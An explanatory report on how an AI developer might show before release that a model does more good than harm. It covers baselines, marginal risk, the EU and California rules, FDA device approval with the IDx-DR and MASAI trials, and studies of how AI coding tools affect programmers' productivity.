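# Showing before deployment that an AI system will do more good than harm

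## What a net-benefit showing is and who asks for one

A net-benefit showing is an argument, supported by evidence, that a decision will do more good than harm. Governments ask for one from companies that want to sell medical devices and from their own agencies that want to issue costly rules. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question each time they decide whether to release a new system. The most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier AI, write software and answer medical questions for many people, but the same abilities might help a few people build a weapon or attack a power grid. Showing that such a system is safe enough doesn't show that it is useful, and a system that carries risks may still do enough good to justify releasing it.

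*Net benefit* is the total of a decision's benefits minus the total of its harms, relative to a stated *baseline*. The baseline is what would happen if the developer did not release the system, or released it later or with more safeguards. In symbols, with B for benefits and H for harms:

net benefit = (B − H, with the release) − (B − H, under the baseline)

Nobody knows the outcomes in advance, so each term is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size times its probability.

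A *safety case* is narrower than a net-benefit showing. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. "Acceptably safe" often means that the risk is below a limit set beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits do not depend on how much benefit the flight or the electricity provides.

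The two tests can therefore give different results. Chemotherapy makes most patients ill and kills some, so it would fail any such limit on risk, yet it does more good than harm for many patients. A useless device with a one-in-a-billion chance of catching fire would pass, even though its net benefit would be negative.

### Four choices behind the number

Anyone who claims a net benefit has to decide what to compare the system against, whose gains and losses count, how far ahead to look, and how much certainty to require. Any of these choices can change whether the result is a net benefit or a net harm.

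Take an invented case. A developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the files afterwards or add safeguards to the copies. The model would bring its users benefits worth $100 million a month. With today's safeguards, misuse would cost an expected $60 million a month, and three more months of safety work would cut that to $10 million. Over the next twelve months the options come out like this:

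| Decision | Months in use | Benefits | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release now | 12 | $1,200m | $720m | $480m |
| Release in three months, better safeguards | 9 | $900m | $90m | $810m |

Releasing now has a net benefit of $480 million compared with not releasing, but minus $330 million compared with releasing three months later. Both figures are correct, so a developer could quote only the flattering one without saying anything false. The case for waiting depends on the model being released as a download. If the developer kept it on its own servers and could upgrade the safeguards in month three, releasing now would have a net benefit of $930 million, more than waiting would.

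The time horizon can also reverse the result. Over five months, releasing now yields $200 million, compared with $180 million for waiting. Waiting yields more only over periods longer than about five and a half months.

The result also depends on whose gains and losses count. If half of the users live abroad and all of the misuse happens at home, a national regulator who counts only residents finds $50 million of benefit and $60 million of harm each month. The release then fails even when compared with no release.

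The *standard of proof* is how sure one must be that the release does more good than harm. The $60 million is a central estimate, and the evidence might be consistent with anything from $20 million to $150 million. Compared with no release, the monthly total then lies between a gain of $80 million and a loss of $50 million. A developer could truthfully show that the release is beneficial using the central estimate, and a critic could reply that it does net harm under the cautious one.

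The invented totals also combine very different kinds of gain and loss. The $100 million a month might be a *diffuse benefit*, a gain that is small for each person but spread over very many, such as one dollar for each of 100 million people. The $720 million of expected harm might come from a *tail risk*, a very unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it can determine the whole sum, such as a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $720 billion. If the true chance is one in 500, expected harm doubles and the twelve-month total falls from plus $480 million to minus $240 million, even though ordinary use has not changed. Both quantities are hard to observe before release, because a gain of a dollar a month is hard to detect among the other changes in a person's life and the disaster will almost certainly not happen during testing.

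### Absolute and marginal risk

The choice of baseline also determines which risk goes into the sum. *Absolute risk* is the whole risk a system poses after safeguards, whatever other developers do. *Marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what other available systems and tools already pose. If a rival's model already gives a would-be poisoner the same help, a new model can have high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk.

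Net benefit is a difference from a baseline, so the risk it counts should be marginal risk. Benefits should be counted the same way. If users could get $90 million of their $100 million a month from the rival's model, the new release adds only $10 million. A developer who claims the full $100 million but counts only the added risk is measuring benefits and risks against different baselines.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, gives the main argument for thinking in marginal terms. If one developer pauses and the others go ahead, the world may end up less safe, because those with the weakest protections then set the pace. The objection is that the baseline changes. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors'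 models, and they warn that total risk can climb undetected. If each model in a series poses 10% more risk than the one before, ten steps multiply the risk by about 2.6, though no single step looks alarming.

### What the current rules ask for

Medical-device law requires a showing of benefit, at least for the riskier devices, and White House memoranda require US federal agencies to weigh the benefits of some of the AI they use. The main laws on frontier models require less, though Anthropic has volunteered to explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

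Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose models four duties, none of which concerns benefits. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Systemic risk, as defined in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, through a model's reach or through its negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society.

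The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which follows the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, requires a risk management system for them. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", in the wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*. The EU's medical-device regulation requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, but the AI Act's sentence doesn't include that comparison.

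The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with Article 55. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out in much more detail what a developer must show. For each systemic risk, a signatory normally defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and uses them with a safety margin to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories may proceed only if it is, and they must justify the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The chapter mentions benefits in one of its opening principles, which favours safety methods that preserve useful abilities, such as biomedical ones. But no measure on assessing, accepting or reporting risk requires a signatory to state what good the model will do.

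A reader also could not reliably work out the net benefit from a Model Report. The Code lets signatories express a risk as a word, such as "moderate", or as a pairing of an unlikely event with a high impact, and a risk described in words cannot be subtracted from a benefit in dollars, such as $1.2 billion.

California's SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a transparency law. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property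 damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a thousand deaths in separate incidents would not count as a catastrophe under the statute.

In its findings, the legislature mentions medicine and wildfire forecasting as benefits and calls for a balance between the technology's benefits and its risks. But developers have no duty to strike that balance themselves. They must list a model's intended uses but need not estimate the benefits of those uses.

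All three texts require risk management but no showing of benefit, so a developer can build a compliance plan around risk alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, provides a template for such a plan in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. Under the template, a developer compares risks with tiers, checks the mitigations, applies safety margins and goes ahead when the risk is acceptable.

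SB 53 and the Code set stricter baselines than many developers do. SB 53 disregards the danger from information already publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore point to a library but not to a rival's chatbot. The Code lets signatories skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either predate the chapter or have passed a full assessment, which limits the gradual rise in risk that marginal comparisons allow. The Code's security rules are looser, requiring no security measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

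There are decent reasons to leave benefits out. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, because it has trouble accounting for public goods and for harms that nobody can quantify. A developer also has a motive to exaggerate its product's benefits. But a limit on acceptable risk already includes a judgment about benefits, since few people would accept even a small chance of catastrophe from a model that did no good. A rule that covers only risk makes that judgment harder to inspect.

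### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the invented case, harm was between $20 million and $150 million a month, against benefits of $100 million. If the developer must prove that the release does more good than harm, the release is blocked, because the net effect might be negative. If a regulator must prove the opposite, the release goes ahead on the same evidence, because the net effect might be positive. Blocking a release because of doubt means that millions of people each lose a little, mostly without ever finding out, while allowing it means that the losses fall on the people harmed if a disaster happens.

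Medical-device law puts the burden of proving net benefit on the manufacturer, and a high-risk device with inconclusive evidence of benefit should stay off the market. The EU's rules for frontier models also put the burden on the developer, who has to show only that the risk is acceptable. Under the EU's code of practice, the safety margin has to allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities, later gains in capability, and safeguards that users get around. The code also invokes the precautionary principle where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment. *Article 55* requires providers who follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

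On paper, doubt counts against release in the EU, but the developer is the first to judge how much doubt there is. It writes and applies the acceptance criteria, and no official has to approve the release beforehand. The developer gives the AI Office the Model Report by launch day, or up to 15 business days later if it has filed an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

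The check comes from enforcement, which is new. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is too early to tell how hard the Office will challenge a developer's own idea of "acceptable".

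California leaves the burden of proof with the state. SB 53 sets no level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish what it must, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, does not report a serious incident or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and a false statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, predicts that enforcement will rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute partly supports that prediction, since it protects whistleblowers and provides for incident reports but gives no state office the job of testing models. If the evidence is inconclusive,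 a model therefore stays on the market unless the developer's own framework rules it out.

Under a voluntary promise such as Anthropic's, the company both makes the case that its system will do more good than harm and judges whether that case is good enough. If the evidence on benefits or risks is inconclusive, the company's leadership decides what to do.

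## How medical devices are shown to do more good than harm

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the maker, decides whether a high-risk medical device can be sold. The maker has to convince the agency, which the law requires to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), explains how reviewers do this.

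Under 21 CFR 860.7 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that the probable health benefits of its intended use "outweigh any probable risks". A separate test of effectiveness requires clinically significant results. The FDA's meaning of "safe" differs from the one in aviation, where the permitted failure rate does not depend on how useful the flight is. An implant whose surgery kills one patient in 100 can be safe in this sense if it helps enough of the others.

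### From intended use to verdict

The maker first states the device's *intended use*, which covers its purpose, the patients it is for and the conditions under which it will be used. The FDA weighs benefits and risks only for that use, so the statement determines who belongs in the trial and which outcomes matter.

Next the maker picks endpoints, the results that the trial will measure. The most convincing are things patients care about, such as living longer, moving better or having less pain. When these take years to appear, the maker may propose a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the real outcome, as blood pressure can for strokes. The FDA accepts surrogates in some cases if they are validated, meaning earlier research has tied changes in the surrogate to changes in the real outcome.

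The next step is to study the device. Randomised trials are the strongest evidence, but the FDA also accepts weaker designs, well-documented case histories and substantial experience with a device already on sale. For some implants, engineers learn more by testing the device until it breaks than doctors learn from a trial lasting a year or two. The FDA does not accept isolated case reports or unsupported opinions as evidence that a device is safe or works, but it may use them to identify devices that may be unsafe or ineffective.

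Finally, the reviewers weigh the following factors:

| Part of the judgment | Factors |
|---|---|
| Benefits | Type and size of the benefit; how likely a patient is to get it; how long it lasts |
| Risks | Severity, number and rate of harmful events, including complications of the procedure; how likely a patient is to suffer one; how long the harm lasts; for diagnostic tests, the results of false positives and false negatives |
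| Both | Certainty of the evidence; outcomes that patients report themselves; the nature of the disease; how much risk patients will accept; alternative treatments; ways to reduce the risk; data from use after approval; whether the device is new and meets an unmet need |

The guidance has no formula for combining them. In one of its hypothetical examples, a company has developed an implant for patients with a severe chronic condition who have tried everything else. The chance of a substantial benefit is 75%. The surgery kills 1% of patients, fewer than 3% suffer harmful events afterwards, and the implant breaks, fails or causes a bad reaction in fewer than 3%. The trial ran for one year, so nobody knows how long the relief lasts. The FDA concludes it would probably approve the implant, because these patients have few alternatives, most of them would accept the risk, and specially trained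 surgeons could reduce it.

Those numbers alone can't settle whether the operation does more good than harm, because they don't show how to weigh relief for 750 people against the deaths of 10. The FDA gets a rough sense of how to weigh them from studies of how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit. Relying on patients' preferences is reasonable when the people who might die are the same people who hope to benefit, and each of them can refuse the operation.

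Under the guidance, a small benefit may not outweigh the risks "unless experienced by a large population of participants". This passage concerns the proportion of participants who benefit. A proportion is enough for judging a device because total benefits and harms both double when the number of patients doubles. A general-purpose AI model may be different, because its hundred-millionth user adds a small benefit but may hardly change the chance of a worldwide disaster.

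The guidance gives less weight to tail risks, because a probable risk needs support from valid scientific evidence and generally cannot be theoretical. An AI developer that applied this rule could leave out a catastrophe that nobody has data on, but it would also have to leave out the cures that its model might someday help discover.

### Three routes to market

The FDA never weighs benefits against risks for most devices. *Premarket approval*, for high-risk devices, requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. The *De Novo* route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA weighs benefits and risks there too, but a smaller benefit can be enough because the risks are smaller.

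The third route, *510(k) clearance*, is named after a section of the device law. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. The maker does not have to provide new proof that the device does more good than harm.

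Nearly all AI devices have taken this third route. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, sorts the FDA's public list by submission number. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* gives an earlier count, from July 2025.

| Route | What the maker shows | AI devices, July 2025 | AI devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
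| Premarket approval | Benefits outweigh risks, with clinical evidence | 16 | 21 (1.3%) |
| De Novo | Benefits outweigh risks, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk | 36 | 40 (2.5%) |
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,195 | 1,553 (96.2%) |

The list grew by 367 devices between the two counts, and 358 of them came through 510(k). The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete, but adding a few missing devices would still leave 510(k) as the route for the great majority.

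A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. Some chains of predicates go back to a De Novo device whose benefits the FDA did weigh, and others to products on sale before Congress passed the device law in 1976. Small differences can add up along a chain, much as they do when AI developers compare each model only with the one before.

There is little published evidence about how these devices affect patients. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Roughly half had no reported clinical performance study, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs also cites a later analysis of 1,357 devices, in which only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. It says a 2025 study of 691 devices in *JAMA Health Forum* found that randomised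 trials were cited for only 1.6% of them and patient outcomes were reported for fewer than 1%.

These studies rely on public summaries, which the FDA notes leave out most of what a company may submit, so some of the missing evidence may exist. But much of it probably doesn't, because a company that only has to show its device is equivalent to an existing one has little reason to run an expensive trial that measures patient outcomes.

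### A test for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR is one of the few AI devices that have gone through the benefit-risk test. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor looking at the image. The FDA granted its De Novo request in April 2018 for a narrow intended use. The device was to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, using photographs from one model of camera.

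Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues ran the main trial in ten US primary-care practices. They enrolled 900 people and obtained complete results for 819. A specialist centre graded a separate, more detailed set of images, and the researchers compared the software's answers with those grades. The software caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (a sensitivity of 87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (a specificity of 90%). The targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could have been a little under the target.

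The software missed 25 people who needed care and referred 65 who did not. Whether it does more good than harm depends on what care patients would otherwise get. If every patient would otherwise have seen a flawless specialist, all 25 missed cases would have been caught. But an FDA official pointed out at the time that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year. If they are as likely to be ill as those who do, even flawless specialists would find only about 99 of the 198 people who needed care.

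The trial also used a surrogate endpoint. It measured agreement with expert graders and did not follow patients' eyesight. Correct referrals are expected to save sight because older studies found that treating retinopathy prevents blindness, and that evidence is strong enough to make this a good surrogate.

### AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial, which was not run for an FDA decision, came closer to measuring what matters to patients. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas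 for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

The primary endpoint was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, and a good screening programme has few of them. The trial tested whether AI support was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than standard reading by more than a chosen margin of 20%. AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so it didn't have to find more cancers to be worth adopting.

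| Result | AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support narrowly passed the test, because the top of that range is below 1.20. The range also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference might be due to chance.

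Sensitivity rose by more than chance would easily explain, but this result also needs careful interpretation. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up could show how many cancers were of each kind. Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, so researchers would have to count those deaths to show that AI support saves lives.

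Even so, MASAI supports a claim of net benefit. Compared with double reading in Sweden, AI support cut the reading work by nearly half, did not produce more false alarms, and was very unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a fifth. The claim may not hold in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

### What a trial without accidents leaves open

Trials are much worse at ruling out rare harms than at measuring common ones. Suppose that a device seriously injures each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n patients all escape injury is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no injuries, set that chance to 5%:

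(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs among n independent patients, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. A trial of 300 patients without a serious event therefore leaves open a risk of up to 1%, and a trial of 3,000 leaves open a risk of up to 0.1%. If a harm never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group, the bound would be about 1 in 18,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require a trial of three million people with no events.

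A remaining 0.1% risk of serious harm is often acceptable for a patient with a severe disease. In a product with 100 million users who each gain a dollar a month, the same risk could mean 100,000 people seriously harmed. Products that give many people a small benefit therefore need much larger trials than products that give a few people a large one.

The rule also assumes that injuries to different patients are independent, and software can easily break that assumption. A surgeon's slip injures one patient, but a faulty update can affect every patient on the same day, and a trial that ended before the update did not test it.

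### Why the method works, and where a general-purpose model breaks it

IDx-DR and the AI in MASAI each had one use, a known population, harms that researchers could count and something to compare the results with. All four are hard to establish for a general-purpose model.

The users of a general-purpose AI system decide what it is for. A developer could list the main uses and test each separately, but testing 500 uses with 3,000 participants each would require 1.5 million people. These tests would still miss the worst harms, which come from uses that the developer forbids. Device law requires weighing the risks of the intended use, which would not include building a weapon. This omission hardly matters for a retinal camera, because a criminal could do little with one.

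MASAI's researchers knew who was eligible and could expect later patients to resemble the women they studied. A chatbot's users can include anyone who gets access to it. A trial of a chatbot would recruit ordinary volunteers and hardly anyone who wants to poison people, although a few such users could account for most of the expected harm.

Some harms from an AI system can be counted, such as wrong answers to medical questions. But a randomised trial detects harm by comparing people who got the product with people who did not. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, both groups would fall ill, and the trial would show no difference. A risky implant is also justified by the patient's consent, but many of the virus's victims would never have used the model or agreed to its risks.

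Frontier AI models lack a stable comparator. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Double reading was still the standard method by then, so the comparison was still useful. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a two-year follow-up would describe a model they had already withdrawn, compared with rival models that had also been replaced.

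The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This is a problem even for ordinary AI devices, which can change after authorization. Since 2022 the law has let a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. This works when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change, but the developer of a general-purpose model often discovers what a new version can do only after training it.

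Researchers could still run a trial of a general-purpose model in a single job. For example, a hospital could randomly assign patients to doctors with or without a chatbot and count diagnostic errors. Such a trial could give good evidence of net benefit for that job, but it wouldn't show whether releasing the model to everyone does more good than harm.

### Generative AI at the FDA

The FDA has met the first of these problems with medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. Generative AI accepts open-ended questions and can do many tasks, so the limits of its intended use are hard to define. The agency's digital health advisers discussed such devices in November 2024, and discussed their use in mental health in November 2025. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative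 AI device. The agency had given "breakthrough" status to one patient-facing application, from RecovryAI, but that status is not permission to sell.

Some generative AI reaches patients without this review. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives personalised wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature for review before launch, MedTech Dive reported. Under US law, software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device. The amount of evidence a chatbot needs can therefore depend on what its maker claims it does.

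On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency acknowledges that the usual approach of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical because the range of both may be too large. It is considering a "competency-based" alternative that borrows from how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the device through benchmark tests and then confirm its performance in clinical use. The amount of evidence could depend on how independently the device acts and how serious a mistake would be.

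Licensing AI systems the way doctors are licensed would be more manageable, but it would answer a different question. A medical licence shows that a doctor is competent, and nobody runs a trial to show that each new doctor does more good than harm. An exam score is a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for patient outcomes, and it is less proven for software than for doctors. People who pass medical exams also share much ordinary judgment that the exams don't test. A flawed model can also harm more patients than a weak doctor can, because every copy repeats the same mistake.

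The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a scheme in which the model's developer could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to cite. Evaluating only the device is sensible for a health regulator, whose job is to judge medical products, but it means that a model could be used in dozens of authorised devices without anyone having asked whether its general release was a net benefit.

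Covington sees no sign that the FDA wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. But the agency has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for close monitoring afterwards. It is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets participants offer certain devices for chronic conditions without prior authorisation while they collect data on real patients. According to MedTech Dive, the pilot had four participants by August 2026, including Limbic, a London company with an AI therapy service. Monitoring suits harms that appear one patient at a time, early enough for someone to prevent the next one, but it offers little protection against a harm that happens all at once.

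*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the discussion paper is not policy and that the FDA received hundreds of comments on it. Formal rules may take months or years. The agency first proposed the plans for pre-approved software changes in 2019 and published its final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

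## Estimating the benefits of a general-purpose model before release

A developer that wants to show net benefit has to estimate what people will gain from a model that hardly anyone has used yet. It can test the new model with a few people or study earlier models that many people use. The table lists the methods from the strongest evidence of benefit to the weakest.

| Method | What it can show | What a developer can have before release |
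|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of people working with and without the model | Whether the model makes them faster or better at chosen tasks | A small trial of the new model, with staff or invited testers |
| Natural experiment, such as comparing people who took up a tool at different times | Effects on ordinary work over months or years | Results for earlier models |
| Survey of how much users would need to be paid to give a model up | What the model is worth to its users, in dollars | Results for earlier models |
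| Benchmark score | Whether the model can solve a fixed set of test problems | Full results for the new model |
| Usage count | That people choose to use the model | Counts for earlier models |

Before release, only trials and benchmarks can test the new model itself. Benchmarks cost much less, but a benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for actual benefit, and is useful only if past increases in it accompanied real gains. Usage counts come from real life, but they don't measure how much each use is worth. Someone who sends 50 messages a day may gain a lot, or only slightly more than they would from a rival's model. Fraudsters' messages also raise the count.

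### Trials with programmers

Some of the best evidence comes from programming, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomised trial that they ran at METR with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public, and had an average of five years' experience with their own project. They listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Fixing the list first was important because AI can lead people to write longer code or split a job into more pieces, which looks like extra output even if they have achieved nothing more. The researchers measured

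change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and people who knew their code very well, so it is weak evidence about beginners or current models. The programmers' mistaken estimates are more worrying for anyone measuring benefits, because they had just used AI on real work and still misjudged whether it sped them up or slowed them down. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the change in the value of their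 work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR staff, who probably had the earlier error in mind, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger and calls its data very weak evidence of their size. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) at once and found it hard to say how long any one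 task had taken.

Trials against "no AI" will probably get even harder to run as people come to depend on AI tools. A developer deciding whether to release a model can partly avoid this problem, because its baseline usually includes its previous model and its rivals' models, and few people would refuse to work for a month with the model they already use. But the gain over the previous model will often be smaller than the gain over no AI, and small gains take a lot of data to detect. METR's interval for the new recruits was 24 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points, roughly the width needed to distinguish a 5% gain from no gain, would require nearly six times as many tasks, because the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks.

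### What happens to the extra code

Natural experiments can follow more people for longer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months, using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

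Some of that rise would have happened without AI. Because the developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could compare each one's output before and after starting, then subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This gives their main estimate, a 46% gain. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. That is plausible, but the estimates still vary widely, even for a single company with unusually good records.

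The developers don't seem to have inflated their pull request counts. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total number of pull requests. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company's spending on Claude Code, by then its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. An estimate of the net benefit should also subtract this spending.

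The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. This is limited evidence that quality held up, because a team can leave a faulty change in place and fix it later. He and colleagues note that their checks do not show the value of the added code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less reassuring data from the vendor Faros AI. Across 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output.

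Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the extra code further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI that the records missed. They studied three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

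| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A developer quoting this study could therefore truthfully claim a gain of 180% in coding activity or 30% in releases. Even the smaller figure may overstate how much users benefited. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps mostly rose but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Their data exclude software that companies write for themselves, and good new apps may need more than three months to find an audience.

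### Why a gain on a task can shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling numbers by *bottlenecks*. AI can write code quickly, but people still review it and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for their work. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that code and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights (the weights are invented) looks like this:

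output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because human effort then sets the limit.

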